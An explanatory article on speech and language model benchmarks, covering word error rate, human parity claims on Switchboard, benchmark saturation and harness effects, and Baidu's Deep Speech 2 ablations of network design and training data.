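# How Fast Neural Models Improve on Benchmarks, and Whether the Gains Generalise

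## Error rates, benchmarks and what it means for a gain to generalise

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine learning models. In these tests, speech recognition systems transcribe recorded telephone calls or audiobooks, image classifiers label photographs, and language models answer questions in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have often halved their error on a benchmark within a year or two. Such a gain *generalises* if it also holds on other material or in actual use.

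A benchmark is nearly always narrower than the ability it stands for. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation problems, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) distinguish a *task*, an abstract description such as "classify images", from a *learning problem*, one dataset with one metric. They define a benchmark as a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is one learning problem within the task of classifying images, which also includes identifying pneumonia on chest X-rays.

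The difference is easy to see in speech recognition, where test recordings are sorted by who is speaking, to whom, and over what microphone. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rough error rates on English speech for good systems from around 2023–24. These systems got 1.4% of words wrong on the cleaner part of a set of audiobooks, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

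### Word error rate

The percentages above are word error rates (WER). To compute one, a program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript, using the fewest possible edits, and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word utterance from a family phone call. Its transcript has six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, so the WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator.

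Evaluators usually strip out "um", expand contractions and put numbers and spellings into one form in both texts before comparing them. Two published figures for the same recordings can therefore differ only because the evaluators prepared the texts differently. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems, two of them in an extra setting as well, and got error rates between 3.9% and 13.6% on English read in a quiet room. When they also counted wrong capitals and punctuation, the range became 8.8% to 22.8%.

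A deeper problem is that word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. Awni Hannun (2017), in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, gives the example "let's meet up Tuesday". Dropping "up" leaves the meaning intact, but replacing "Tuesday" with "today" changes the day of the meeting. Each transcript has one error in four words, so both have a WER of 25%. Hannun prefers the semantic error rate, which is the share of utterances whose meaning the system gets wrong. By that measure, only the second transcript is an error.

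The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. At a WER of 5%, a system gets about one word in 20 wrong, so if sentences are 20 words long, every sentence could contain a mistake. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a WER of 9% on a dictation of eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing entirely.

Their measurements suggest that this matters in practice. Two commercial systems, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, had almost the same WER on the quiet recordings, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all the difference came from missed words. The whispered set was only 16 messages read by one member of the team, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 52 percentage points. But the team also played the systems whispered recordings of 107 other speakers.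 The four systems that had missed many words before, including Zoom's, again missed between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others missed under 2%.

Several groups have tried to replace WER. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes a version of Hannun's semantic error rate in which a language model judges, over three rounds of voting, whether each transcript keeps the intended meaning. The result then also depends on the judge. The ranking of systems can change with the measure, as *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Different uses also call for different measures. A wrong speaker label does little harm in live captions, because viewers can often see who is talking, whereas a summary needs the meaning but not the filler words.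 *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) concludes that no single metric is ideal for long meetings. WER survives partly because anyone with the two texts and the tidying rules can recompute it, which is useful for comparisons that span decades.

### Absolute and relative reductions

Suppose a system's word error rate (WER) falls from 10% to 6%. The absolute reduction is 4 percentage points, and the relative reduction, the share of the old error that has been removed, is 40%. Reports of fast progress nearly always use the relative figure. That is fair, but they should also give the starting rate, because a 50% relative reduction from 2% to 1% removes only one error per hundred words.

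Now suppose that the same system's error rate for speakers with a different accent starts at 20% and falls to 12%, which is also a relative gain of 40%. The absolute gap between the two groups has shrunk from 10 points to 6, but the second group's error rate is still twice the first's. It is therefore accurate to say either that the gap is closing or that the disadvantage is unchanged. The absolute figure matters more to someone who corrects transcripts by hand, because each error takes time to fix, while the relative figure is more useful for judging whether a new training method helps both groups alike.

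Near 100% accuracy, percentage points measure improvement poorly, so some studies use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which has no upper or lower limit. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 90% is as large as a rise from 90% to about 98.8%, because each multiplies that ratio by nine.

### Three senses of generalising

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, use the development set to choose between versions and settings, and keep the test set for the final score. They separate the data because a model can overfit, which means it fits its training examples more closely than the underlying pattern and so does worse on new examples.

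The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describe the held-out test set as a sample used to estimate what we want to know, the model's expected error on a random future example. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that this estimate assumes training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Future examples must also come from that source. These conditions roughly hold within a benchmark because of how the benchmark is built, but they often fail outside it.

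"The gain generalises" can mean different things. The most modest claim is that the gain extends to new items of the same kind. Switchboard, a widely used speech benchmark, has a test set of 40 telephone conversations between strangers, all native English speakers. A gain on it generalises to new items if it would also appear on 40 other calls recorded in the same way. The gain might not appear there if developers have tested on the original calls so often that they have tuned their systems to them, or if test items have leaked into the training data (contamination). Liao and colleagues cite a check on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, which found that 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. When these were removed, some models' performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

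A stronger claim is that the gain holds under different conditions, such as another accent, a noisy room or a different subject. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The shift can be small. CallHome, the set of family calls in the textbook's list, is also telephone English, but relatives talk more casually than strangers do. An IBM team pointed out in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that the available training data was almost entirely of the Switchboard type, so it did not match the CallHome test data. Noise can cause a much larger shift. According to Hannun, the signal-to-noise ratio in a moving car can be as low as −5 decibels, which means that the noise is stronger than the speech.

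The most ambitious claim is that a gain carries over to other tasks or to real use. Better transcription might lead to better meeting summaries, or let people dictate messages with fewer corrections. But the model is only one part of the product people use. Mansoor and colleagues ran OpenAI's Whisper model with and without a small program that first discards audio it classes as silence. On whispered speech, the WER was 10.1% without the program and 51.4% with it.

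Liao and colleagues use two terms from measurement theory. Internal validity concerns whether a result is sound within one dataset and metric, including on new items of the same kind. External validity concerns whether progress carries over to anything else. Holding up on new items of the same kind is close to a precondition for external validity, since a gain that disappears on 40 similar phone calls is unlikely to reappear in a car, but it is only weak evidence that the gain will carry over further. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, refers to "a slew of reasons" why results transfer badly from benchmarks to the real world.

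### How precise a score is

Even for new items of the same kind, a score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a vast pool of questions that its makers could have used. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between that score and the one it would get on the whole pool, is

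SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, the size of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

A rival that scores 84% on the same test leads by 4 points. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points and the interval is plus or minus 4.8 points, so the lead could be luck. But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If their question-by-question results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.7 points and the lead is distinguishable from zero. Miller recommends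 this paired comparison wherever possible.

The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was three times what the formula gives. In speech recognition, too, an error on one word makes errors on its neighbours much more likely. Using the total number of words as n would therefore overstate the precision, so Jurafsky and Martin describe a standard test that compares two systems segment by segment.

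The standard error formula is also less reliable for small tests and very high scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. For a model that answers every question correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. This is a problem for benchmarks whose best scores are close to the maximum. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals, such as the Wilson score interval, which work better in both cases.

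None of these error bars cover a change of conditions. Mansoor and colleagues note that the intervals for their English results describe variation across messages, not across speakers. A very large test can measure a model's score on one kind of speech to a tenth of a point without showing how the model would score on another kind.

### Human baselines

People often judge a falling error rate against a human baseline, the score of some group of people on the same test. That score depends heavily on who those people were and how they worked.

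In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft's researchers measured human error by sending the test recordings through the company's ordinary transcription service, where one professional transcribes and a second corrects. The transcribers heard the same short audio segments as the machine and had error rates of 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on CallHome. IBM's team used a more involved process, and its best transcriber reached 6.8% on CallHome. A system with a 9% error rate on CallHome would therefore be better than humans by Microsoft's measurement but worse by IBM's.

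Human error rates depend heavily on how carefully people transcribe. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports earlier work on a similar set of telephone calls, in which very careful transcription gave error rates of 4.1–4.5% and quick transcription 9.6%. With the careful method, 95% of the disagreements between transcribers were judgement calls over contractions, hesitations or rapid speech. Some of the last few per cent of word error rate may therefore measure agreement with one transcriber's habits. Familiarity with an accent also matters. In a comparison that Hannun discusses, human transcribers did worse on non-American accents, which he thinks is probably because most of them were American.

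*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and found that participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $17 an hour. Some scores were averages over individuals, while others came from a majority vote of five workers on 100 items per task. A majority vote can score well above the individuals in it. If five people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, now asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under, which is more detail than most older baselines come with.

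### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have several ways to study how fast models improve and whether the gains generalise, and each suits a different question. Records of the best scores over time show how fast error rates fell, but they can't separate the causes, because data, computing power and methods all changed together. Controlled experiments called ablations can separate them, at least for one system, by changing a single component and measuring the error again. Nobody can rerun the history of a whole field, so researchers use statistical decompositions to divide its gains among data, computing power and better algorithms, which requires assumptions about how these combine. Theory gives conditions under which a gain on one distribution should carry over to another.

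Researchers test whether a gain holds on new items by building fresh test sets with the original method and running the old models on them. They test whether it holds across accents, noise and subject matter by running the same systems under several conditions. Comparisons of many models across many tests show whether the leaders on one test also lead on others, and studies of use show whether people get more or better work done with a higher-scoring model. Trend estimates make the broadest inference, from the pace of improvement on benchmarks to the pace of improvement in capability, and they are only as reliable as the link between the two.

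## Records over time: how fast error rates have fallen

The simplest way to see how fast models have improved is to list the best published scores on one benchmark by date. This only works if people keep using the benchmark for a long time. Speech researchers have used Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, since the 1990s.

### Switchboard, 1995 to 2021

Early systems for recognising conversational speech usually had word error rates of around 70%, according to a 1995 paper by Jeanrenaud and colleagues quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016). Their own system's rate was around 50%. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996, the same technology had error rates above 45% on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, but below 5% on speech read aloud.

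Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that a strong system had an error rate of 43% in 1995, Cambridge University's had 19.3% in 2000, and IBM's winning entry in a 2004 government evaluation had 15.2%. Error rates then plateaued at around 15% in the mid-2000s, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units, ended the plateau. By 2015 several groups could reach 12–14% with much simpler systems than before, and IBM had reached 8.0%.

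These early figures come from different recordings. The standard test calls date from 2000, so the 1995 system can't have been tested on them, and the 2004 evaluation used other calls. IBM later tested one of its 2017 models, which got 7.2% of words wrong on the 2000 Switchboard calls and 10.1% on the 2004 calls. If the 2004 calls were also harder for older systems, comparing 15.2% in 2004 with 8.0% in 2015 overstates how fast systems improved.

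The comparison is cleaner from 2015 on, because IBM and Microsoft both reported scores on the calls from 2000, usually along with CallHome, the set of calls between relatives and friends. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a record error rate of 6.2%, and Microsoft lowered it again a month later. The last entry in the table is *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

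| Date | Team | Switchboard | CallHome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% | Saon and colleagues |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | – | Xiong and colleagues |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* |
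| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – | Xiong and colleagues |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | Tüske and colleagues |

Between May 2015 and August 2017, the record error rate on Switchboard fell by 36%. Even at that fast pace, an error rate takes about three and a half years to halve. Over the following four years, the record fell by only another 16%. Between IBM's 2017 and 2021 systems, the error rate fell more on CallHome (34%) than on Switchboard (22%).

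The teams attributed the gains to many changes made together. Saon and colleagues credited larger models, more training data, a mix of network designs and stronger language models, which judge how likely a sequence of words is. In 2017 Microsoft's team described its gain as the sum of small improvements to every component. Baidu's researchers went further and measured the effect of individual changes to their Deep Speech 2 system.

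The records also come from systems that few people would use. Microsoft's September 2016 system combined the outputs of many networks to reach an error rate of 6.2%, while Microsoft's best single system scored 6.9%. One type of network in the October system took almost 12 seconds to process each second of speech on an ordinary processor, though only 0.15 seconds on a graphics chip.

Commercial services lagged well behind research systems. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of services from IBM, Google, Amazon and Microsoft on the Switchboard calls in early 2022. With the original scoring files, error rates ranged from 8.3% to 12.4%. Microsoft's service scored 8.6%, although the company's researchers had reported 5.1% in 2017. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the services received each side of a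 call as one five-minute file, while research systems usually get the audio already cut into utterances.

### The human parity claims

For years, speech researchers took 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Saon and colleagues used that figure in 2015, when they extrapolated from past progress and predicted that machines could match people within a decade. Microsoft claimed to have done it 17 months later.

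Part of the reason is that the estimate of human error had risen. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Microsoft's team traced the old 4% estimate to a "personal communication" with no data that anyone could check. In the team's own test, professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. The system's 5.8% would have been clearly worse than the old human estimate. Even against the new one, its lead on Switchboard was only about 20 words in 21,400, and Xiong and colleagues later described the two rates as not statistically different.

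The professionals and the machine had nearly equal total error rates but made different kinds of mistakes. On CallHome, the professionals substituted a wrong word for 4.1% of the words and left out 6.5%, while the machine substituted 6.5% and left out 3.3%. Microsoft's team thought this difference might come from people's reluctance to write down something uncertain, or from pressure to work quickly.

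IBM thought 5.9% looked high compared with the old 4% figure, so it hired the transcription company Appen to repeat the measurement. Three transcribers, picked for their past work, each spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recording on a first pass and listened three or four times. A fourth person then checked the transcripts. According to Xiong and colleagues, IBM's transcribers could also use the surrounding conversation, whereas Microsoft's heard isolated segments. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers, unlike Microsoft's, knew they were in an experiment.

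IBM's three transcripts, after checking, had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard, and 6.8%, 7.6% and 7.8% on CallHome. IBM used the best transcriber's rates, 5.1% and 6.8%, as its human baseline. Choosing the best of three makes people look slightly more accurate. This matters on Switchboard, where the best and worst transcripts differ by 0.5 percentage points and the best is 0.8 points below Microsoft's 5.9%, but it hardly matters on CallHome, where even the worst transcript was far below 11.3%.

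Most of the CallHome difference came from skipped words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. The recordings were the same, so the human error rate changed mainly because IBM's transcribers worked more slowly and carefully. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) reports that Microsoft's team adjusted the clean-up of the human transcripts by trial and error, and describes this as effectively "cheating" in the transcribers' favour, so the team had not biased the comparison against people.

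By IBM's standard, no machine had reached parity with human transcribers in March 2017. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard, close to that of its best human transcriber, and 10.3% on CallHome, where it was well behind. In August, Microsoft announced that it had reached 5.1%, which matched the stricter human figure, but only on Switchboard. Microsoft listed accented speech and distant microphones in noisy places among the problems still to solve.

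IBM's 2021 system finally matched the best transcriber's 6.8% error rate on CallHome, but Tüske and colleagues had tuned its decoding settings on the same calls. They ran their best systems on two other test sets to guard against overfitting, but IBM had no human scores on those. Switchboard has a similar weakness. IBM had found in 2017 that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and that its models were very good at memorising speech patterns. Switchboard results therefore largely reflect performance on familiar voices.

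### Correcting the answer key

A record can also fall without a new model. Tüske and colleagues believed that their IBM system's 4.3% error rate was practically the limit of the benchmark. A year later, Faria and colleagues rescored the same system's output and got 2.3%.

A professional linguist checked the reference transcripts against the audio, and most of the corrections concerned contractions. A script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction in the reference, so "I'm" became "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. Correcting the references reduced IBM's error rate from 4.4% to 2.7%, and more lenient rules for hesitations and murmurs such as "uh-huh" accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

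The corrected references lowered the error rate of each of the six systems tested by 1.7 to 2.4 points, whether the system was good or bad. If errors in the original references inflated older systems' error rates by a similar amount, the official series understates how fast later systems improved. IBM's fall from 5.5% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2021 is a relative reduction of 22%. Subtracting two points from both figures gives a fall from 3.5% to 2.3%, or 34%, the same relative reduction as on CallHome. This is a rough calculation because nobody has rescored the 2017 output, but it suggests that some of the slowdown after 2017 came from errors in the references.

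Faria and colleagues also bought new human transcripts and scored them in the same way. Two services that offer careful transcripts with speaker labels, at $1.25 and $2.75 a minute, had error rates of 4.8% and 4.3%. Two without labels, at $0.79 and $2.00 a minute, had error rates of 13.0% and 11.7%. About 97% of the words these two wrote were correct, but they left many words out, and the missing labels made their transcripts harder to score. IBM's system had a lower error rate than all four services, with the help of pre-cut audio and familiar speakers. Human error rates on the same calls in 2022 thus ranged from about 4% to 13%, depending on the service.

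### LibriSpeech and ImageNet

LibriSpeech, the set of audiobook recordings, has a shorter history, and its error rates have levelled off more clearly. Its test has a clean part and a harder part called "other". Panayotov and colleagues, who released it in 2015, reported error rates of about 5.5% on the clean part and 14.0% on the harder part. By late 2020 a Google team led by Yu Zhang had reached 1.4% and 2.6%. Errors on the clean part had therefore halved about every three years, and those on the harder part somewhat faster.

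Error rates have changed little since then. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.18–1.38% on the clean part and 2.68–3.40% on the other. These may not be the lowest rates achieved, but those on the clean part are within a few tenths of a percentage point of the 2020 result.

Partly for this reason, speech researchers now prefer to average results across several tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) assumes that no single dataset is enough, and by March 2026 it compared 86 models on 12 datasets. In September 2026 a system from Petrocheilos and colleagues averaged a word error rate of 4.26% on the leaderboard's eight public English sets and ranked only eleventh. Its error rate was 25.88% on live Greek recordings from noisy places.

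Image recognition improved faster. In the annual ImageNet competition, a model had five guesses at the label of each photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. A deep neural network won in 2012 with 16.4%, and by 2015 the winning rate was 3.6%, so errors halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2015. The winner of the last competition, in 2017, had an error rate of 2.3%. Most new models now score near the maximum on ImageNet, so researchers need other benchmarks to tell them apart.

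### When a benchmark stops separating the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how common saturation is among tests of language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mostly because developers use them in their reports or other researchers cite them often.

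Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap. For a model with score s on a test of n questions, they estimate the uncertainty as

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

This is the usual standard error with √n in place of n. The tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with n itself the largest tests would have looked almost free of uncertainty. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth-best, the rest of the calculation is

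R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation.

Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The uncertainty in the gap is 10.3 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, so the test counts as highly saturated. With the usual standard error, the uncertainty would be 2.3 points and the index 0.05, so the same test would count as having low saturation.

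Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter. When they used n instead of √n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, though most moved by just one category and the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking therefore deserves more trust than their headline count, which is that 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high saturation.

Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age still mattered in a model that accounted for the other properties. The figure for the young benchmarks is notably high.

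The other predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap between models. The finding doesn't show that models take longer to master large tests, but it is still useful to test designers, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Many developers keep test questions secret, hoping to make their benchmarks last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no such benefit and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It also provides little evidence about whether secrecy prevents contamination, which is a separate problem.

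High saturation doesn't always mean that models have mastered the task, either. The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which every leading model is stuck at 40% looks just as saturated as one on which they all score 99%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, used the index to compare types of task. The saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Majumdar argues that a better model can't close the whole gap because good writing depends on the reader's tastes and other things that the prompt leaves out.

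### Newer tests, revised questions and different harnesses

Benchmark makers have responded with harder tests, but models have reached near-maximum scores on some of these within months. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026.

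The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such corrections can raise a score by themselves, since a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. They can hardly explain all of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they make it impossible to say exactly how much of it came from better models.

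A score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools used to run a model on the test. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The highest score among leading models was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during long tasks.

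The 99.9% score is the better guide to what someone could get from Astra with OpenAI's tools, while the 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models on the standard harness. Charting only the higher score would attribute to the model 37 points that came from the change of harness.

The effect also appears outside puzzles. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone can shift a score by up to 15 points. If a new model scores ten points higher than last year's but was run with a different harness, the model itself may be no better.

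## A controlled case: how one laboratory cut its speech errors by 43% in a year

Records of the best scores don't show how much each cause contributed to falling error rates, but researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured many of the causes one by one. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) introduced their first system in December 2014, and *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) presented its successor twelve months later. On 3,300 of Baidu's own recordings, a mixture of accented, noisy and spontaneous speech, the word error rate fell from 24.0% to 13.6%, a relative reduction of 43%. The team also ran both systems on public tests of read, accented and noisy speech, so the case can help show both where the gain came from and how far it generalised.

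### From sound to text

Older speech recognisers consisted of several separately designed parts, such as a pronunciation dictionary and a procedure for adapting to each speaker. Deep Speech replaced most of these with a single neural network. Its input is a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. At each time step, the network assigns a probability to every letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank", which means no new character. Recurrent layers pass information forwards and backwards between time steps, so the network can use the sounds before and after a given moment.

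The training method, connectionist temporal classification, let Baidu use transcripts that don't mark when each letter was spoken. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the transcript with the audio, then adjusts the network to raise the total.

Left to itself, the network spells by ear. For "are there any tickets for the game", it produced "arther n tickets for the game". A separate language model, trained on large amounts of text, corrects many such errors. The full system searches for the transcript y with the highest score

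Q(y) = log p_network(y | audio) + α log p_language(y) + β × (number of words in y)

where the team chose the weights α and β on a development set.

The language model cut the error rate of a network with one recurrent layer from 27.8% to 14.4%, and that of a network with seven from 14.9% to 9.5%. The deeper network benefited less, probably because it had already learned more about English from the transcripts, as Amodei and colleagues suggest. The language model supplied some of the same knowledge as the extra layers, so adding it reduced the deeper network's advantage over the shallow one from 46% fewer errors to 34% fewer.

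### Changes to the network

In the team's comparisons, "DS1" is a single small network. It had one recurrent layer and 38 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, according to Silicon Valley AI Lab's conference poster *Deep Speech 2*. DS1 is a simplified version of the 2014 system, which averaged the outputs of several networks.

Amodei and colleagues also tested a network of this description on their development set, 2,048 utterances of mostly read speech. Its error rate was 13.55%, compared with 7.73% for the final network. That is a reduction of 43.0%, nearly the same as the headline gain, and both networks had learned from the same 11,940 hours of speech. Changes to the network can therefore produce a gain of this size without any new data. The published experiments allow a rough division into steps:

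| Change | Error before | Error after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven recurrent layers instead of one, same number of parameters | 13.55% | 10.83% | 20% |
| Batch normalisation | 10.83% | 9.52% | 12% |
| Three two-dimensional convolutional layers instead of one one-dimensional layer | 9.52% | 8.61% | 10% |
| 100 million parameters instead of about 35 million, with longer time steps and letter pairs as output | 8.61% | 7.73% | 10% |

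Batch normalisation makes deep networks easier to train by rescaling the signals inside the network, using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. Its measured contribution depends on the order in which the table adds the changes. In the network with one recurrent layer, it raised the error rate from 13.55% to 14.40%. If the table added it before the extra layers, it would count as a 6% increase in errors, and the extra layers would count as a 34% reduction. The combined fall from 13.55% to 9.52% is a sound measurement, but there is no unique way to divide it between the two changes.

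Another technique, SortaGrad, presents the training recordings from shortest to longest on the first pass, because long recordings can make early training unstable. Without batch normalisation, it reduced the deep network's error rate from 11.96% to 10.83%. With batch normalisation, it reduced the rate only from 9.78% to 9.52%. Adding the two techniques' separate gains would therefore overstate their combined effect.

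The convolutional layers are more relevant to whether gains generalise. They scan the spectrogram with small filters. A one-dimensional layer moves its filters only along time, while a two-dimensional layer also moves them across frequencies, which helps it recognise the same sound at a higher or lower pitch. The team used an ordinary development set and a noisy one from CHiME, a public collection of sentences read in places such as buses and cafés. Switching to three two-dimensional layers reduced errors by 10% on the ordinary set and by 24% on the noisy one. Three one-dimensional layers lowered the ordinary error rate from 9.52% to 9.20% but raised the noisy one from 19.36% to 20.22%, a decline that testing on the ordinary set alone would have missed.

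Increasing the network's size also helped more in noise. Among networks of the same design, going from 18 to 100 million parameters cut the error rate from 10.59% to 7.78% on the ordinary set (a 27% reduction) and from 21.38% to 14.17% on the noisy one (34%). These networks used gated recurrent units, which have extra controls over what the network keeps from earlier time steps. At 38 million parameters, gated units clearly beat simple ones at every depth. But at 100 million, a deeper network of simple units did as well on the ordinary set (7.73%) and better on the noisy one (13.06%), so a result from a small network may not hold for a large one.

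The same changes worked in Mandarin, a very different language, after the team retrained the networks on Mandarin speech. The deepest network, with batch normalisation and two-dimensional convolution, got 5.81% of characters wrong on the development set, compared with 7.13% for a shallow network of similar size. On noisy recordings, the error rates were 7.93% and 15.41% respectively. Each language still needed thousands of hours of its own data.

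### More training data

To measure the effect of data, Amodei and colleagues trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random samples of their English recordings. They got these word error rates:

| Hours of speech | Ordinary development set | Noisy development set |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

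The team described the results as a power law, in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor, and estimated that each tenfold increase in data cuts errors by about 40%. This estimate fits the second tenfold increase well, which cut errors by 39% on ordinary speech and 41% on noisy speech, but it understates the first, which cut them by 53% and 55%.

A power law has the form

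WER = a × hours^(−b)

and appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best straight line through the five ordinary results gives a = 102 and b = 0.273, or a 47% reduction per tenfold increase. It misses in a systematic way. The line gives 27.7% at 120 hours and 7.9% at 12,000, both below the measured rates, but 14.8% at 1,200 hours, which is too high. The measured curve is flattening.

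One possible reason is that some of the error doesn't depend on the amount of data. The usual formula for such curves, as *OWLS* (2025) sets it out in a later study of speech models, adds a constant for this part. Here a constant of 5.6 gives

WER = 5.6 + 214 × hours^(−0.46)

which comes within about 0.1 percentage points of all five ordinary results. It is easy to fit five points with three adjustable numbers, though, and the same kind of curve fits the noisy results less well, missing one of them by 1.4 points.

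The choice of formula matters most beyond the range of the data. For 120,000 hours of speech, the straight line predicts an error rate of 4.2%, another 39% reduction would give 5.2%, and the curve with a constant predicts 6.6%. Five measurements are too few to determine which is right.

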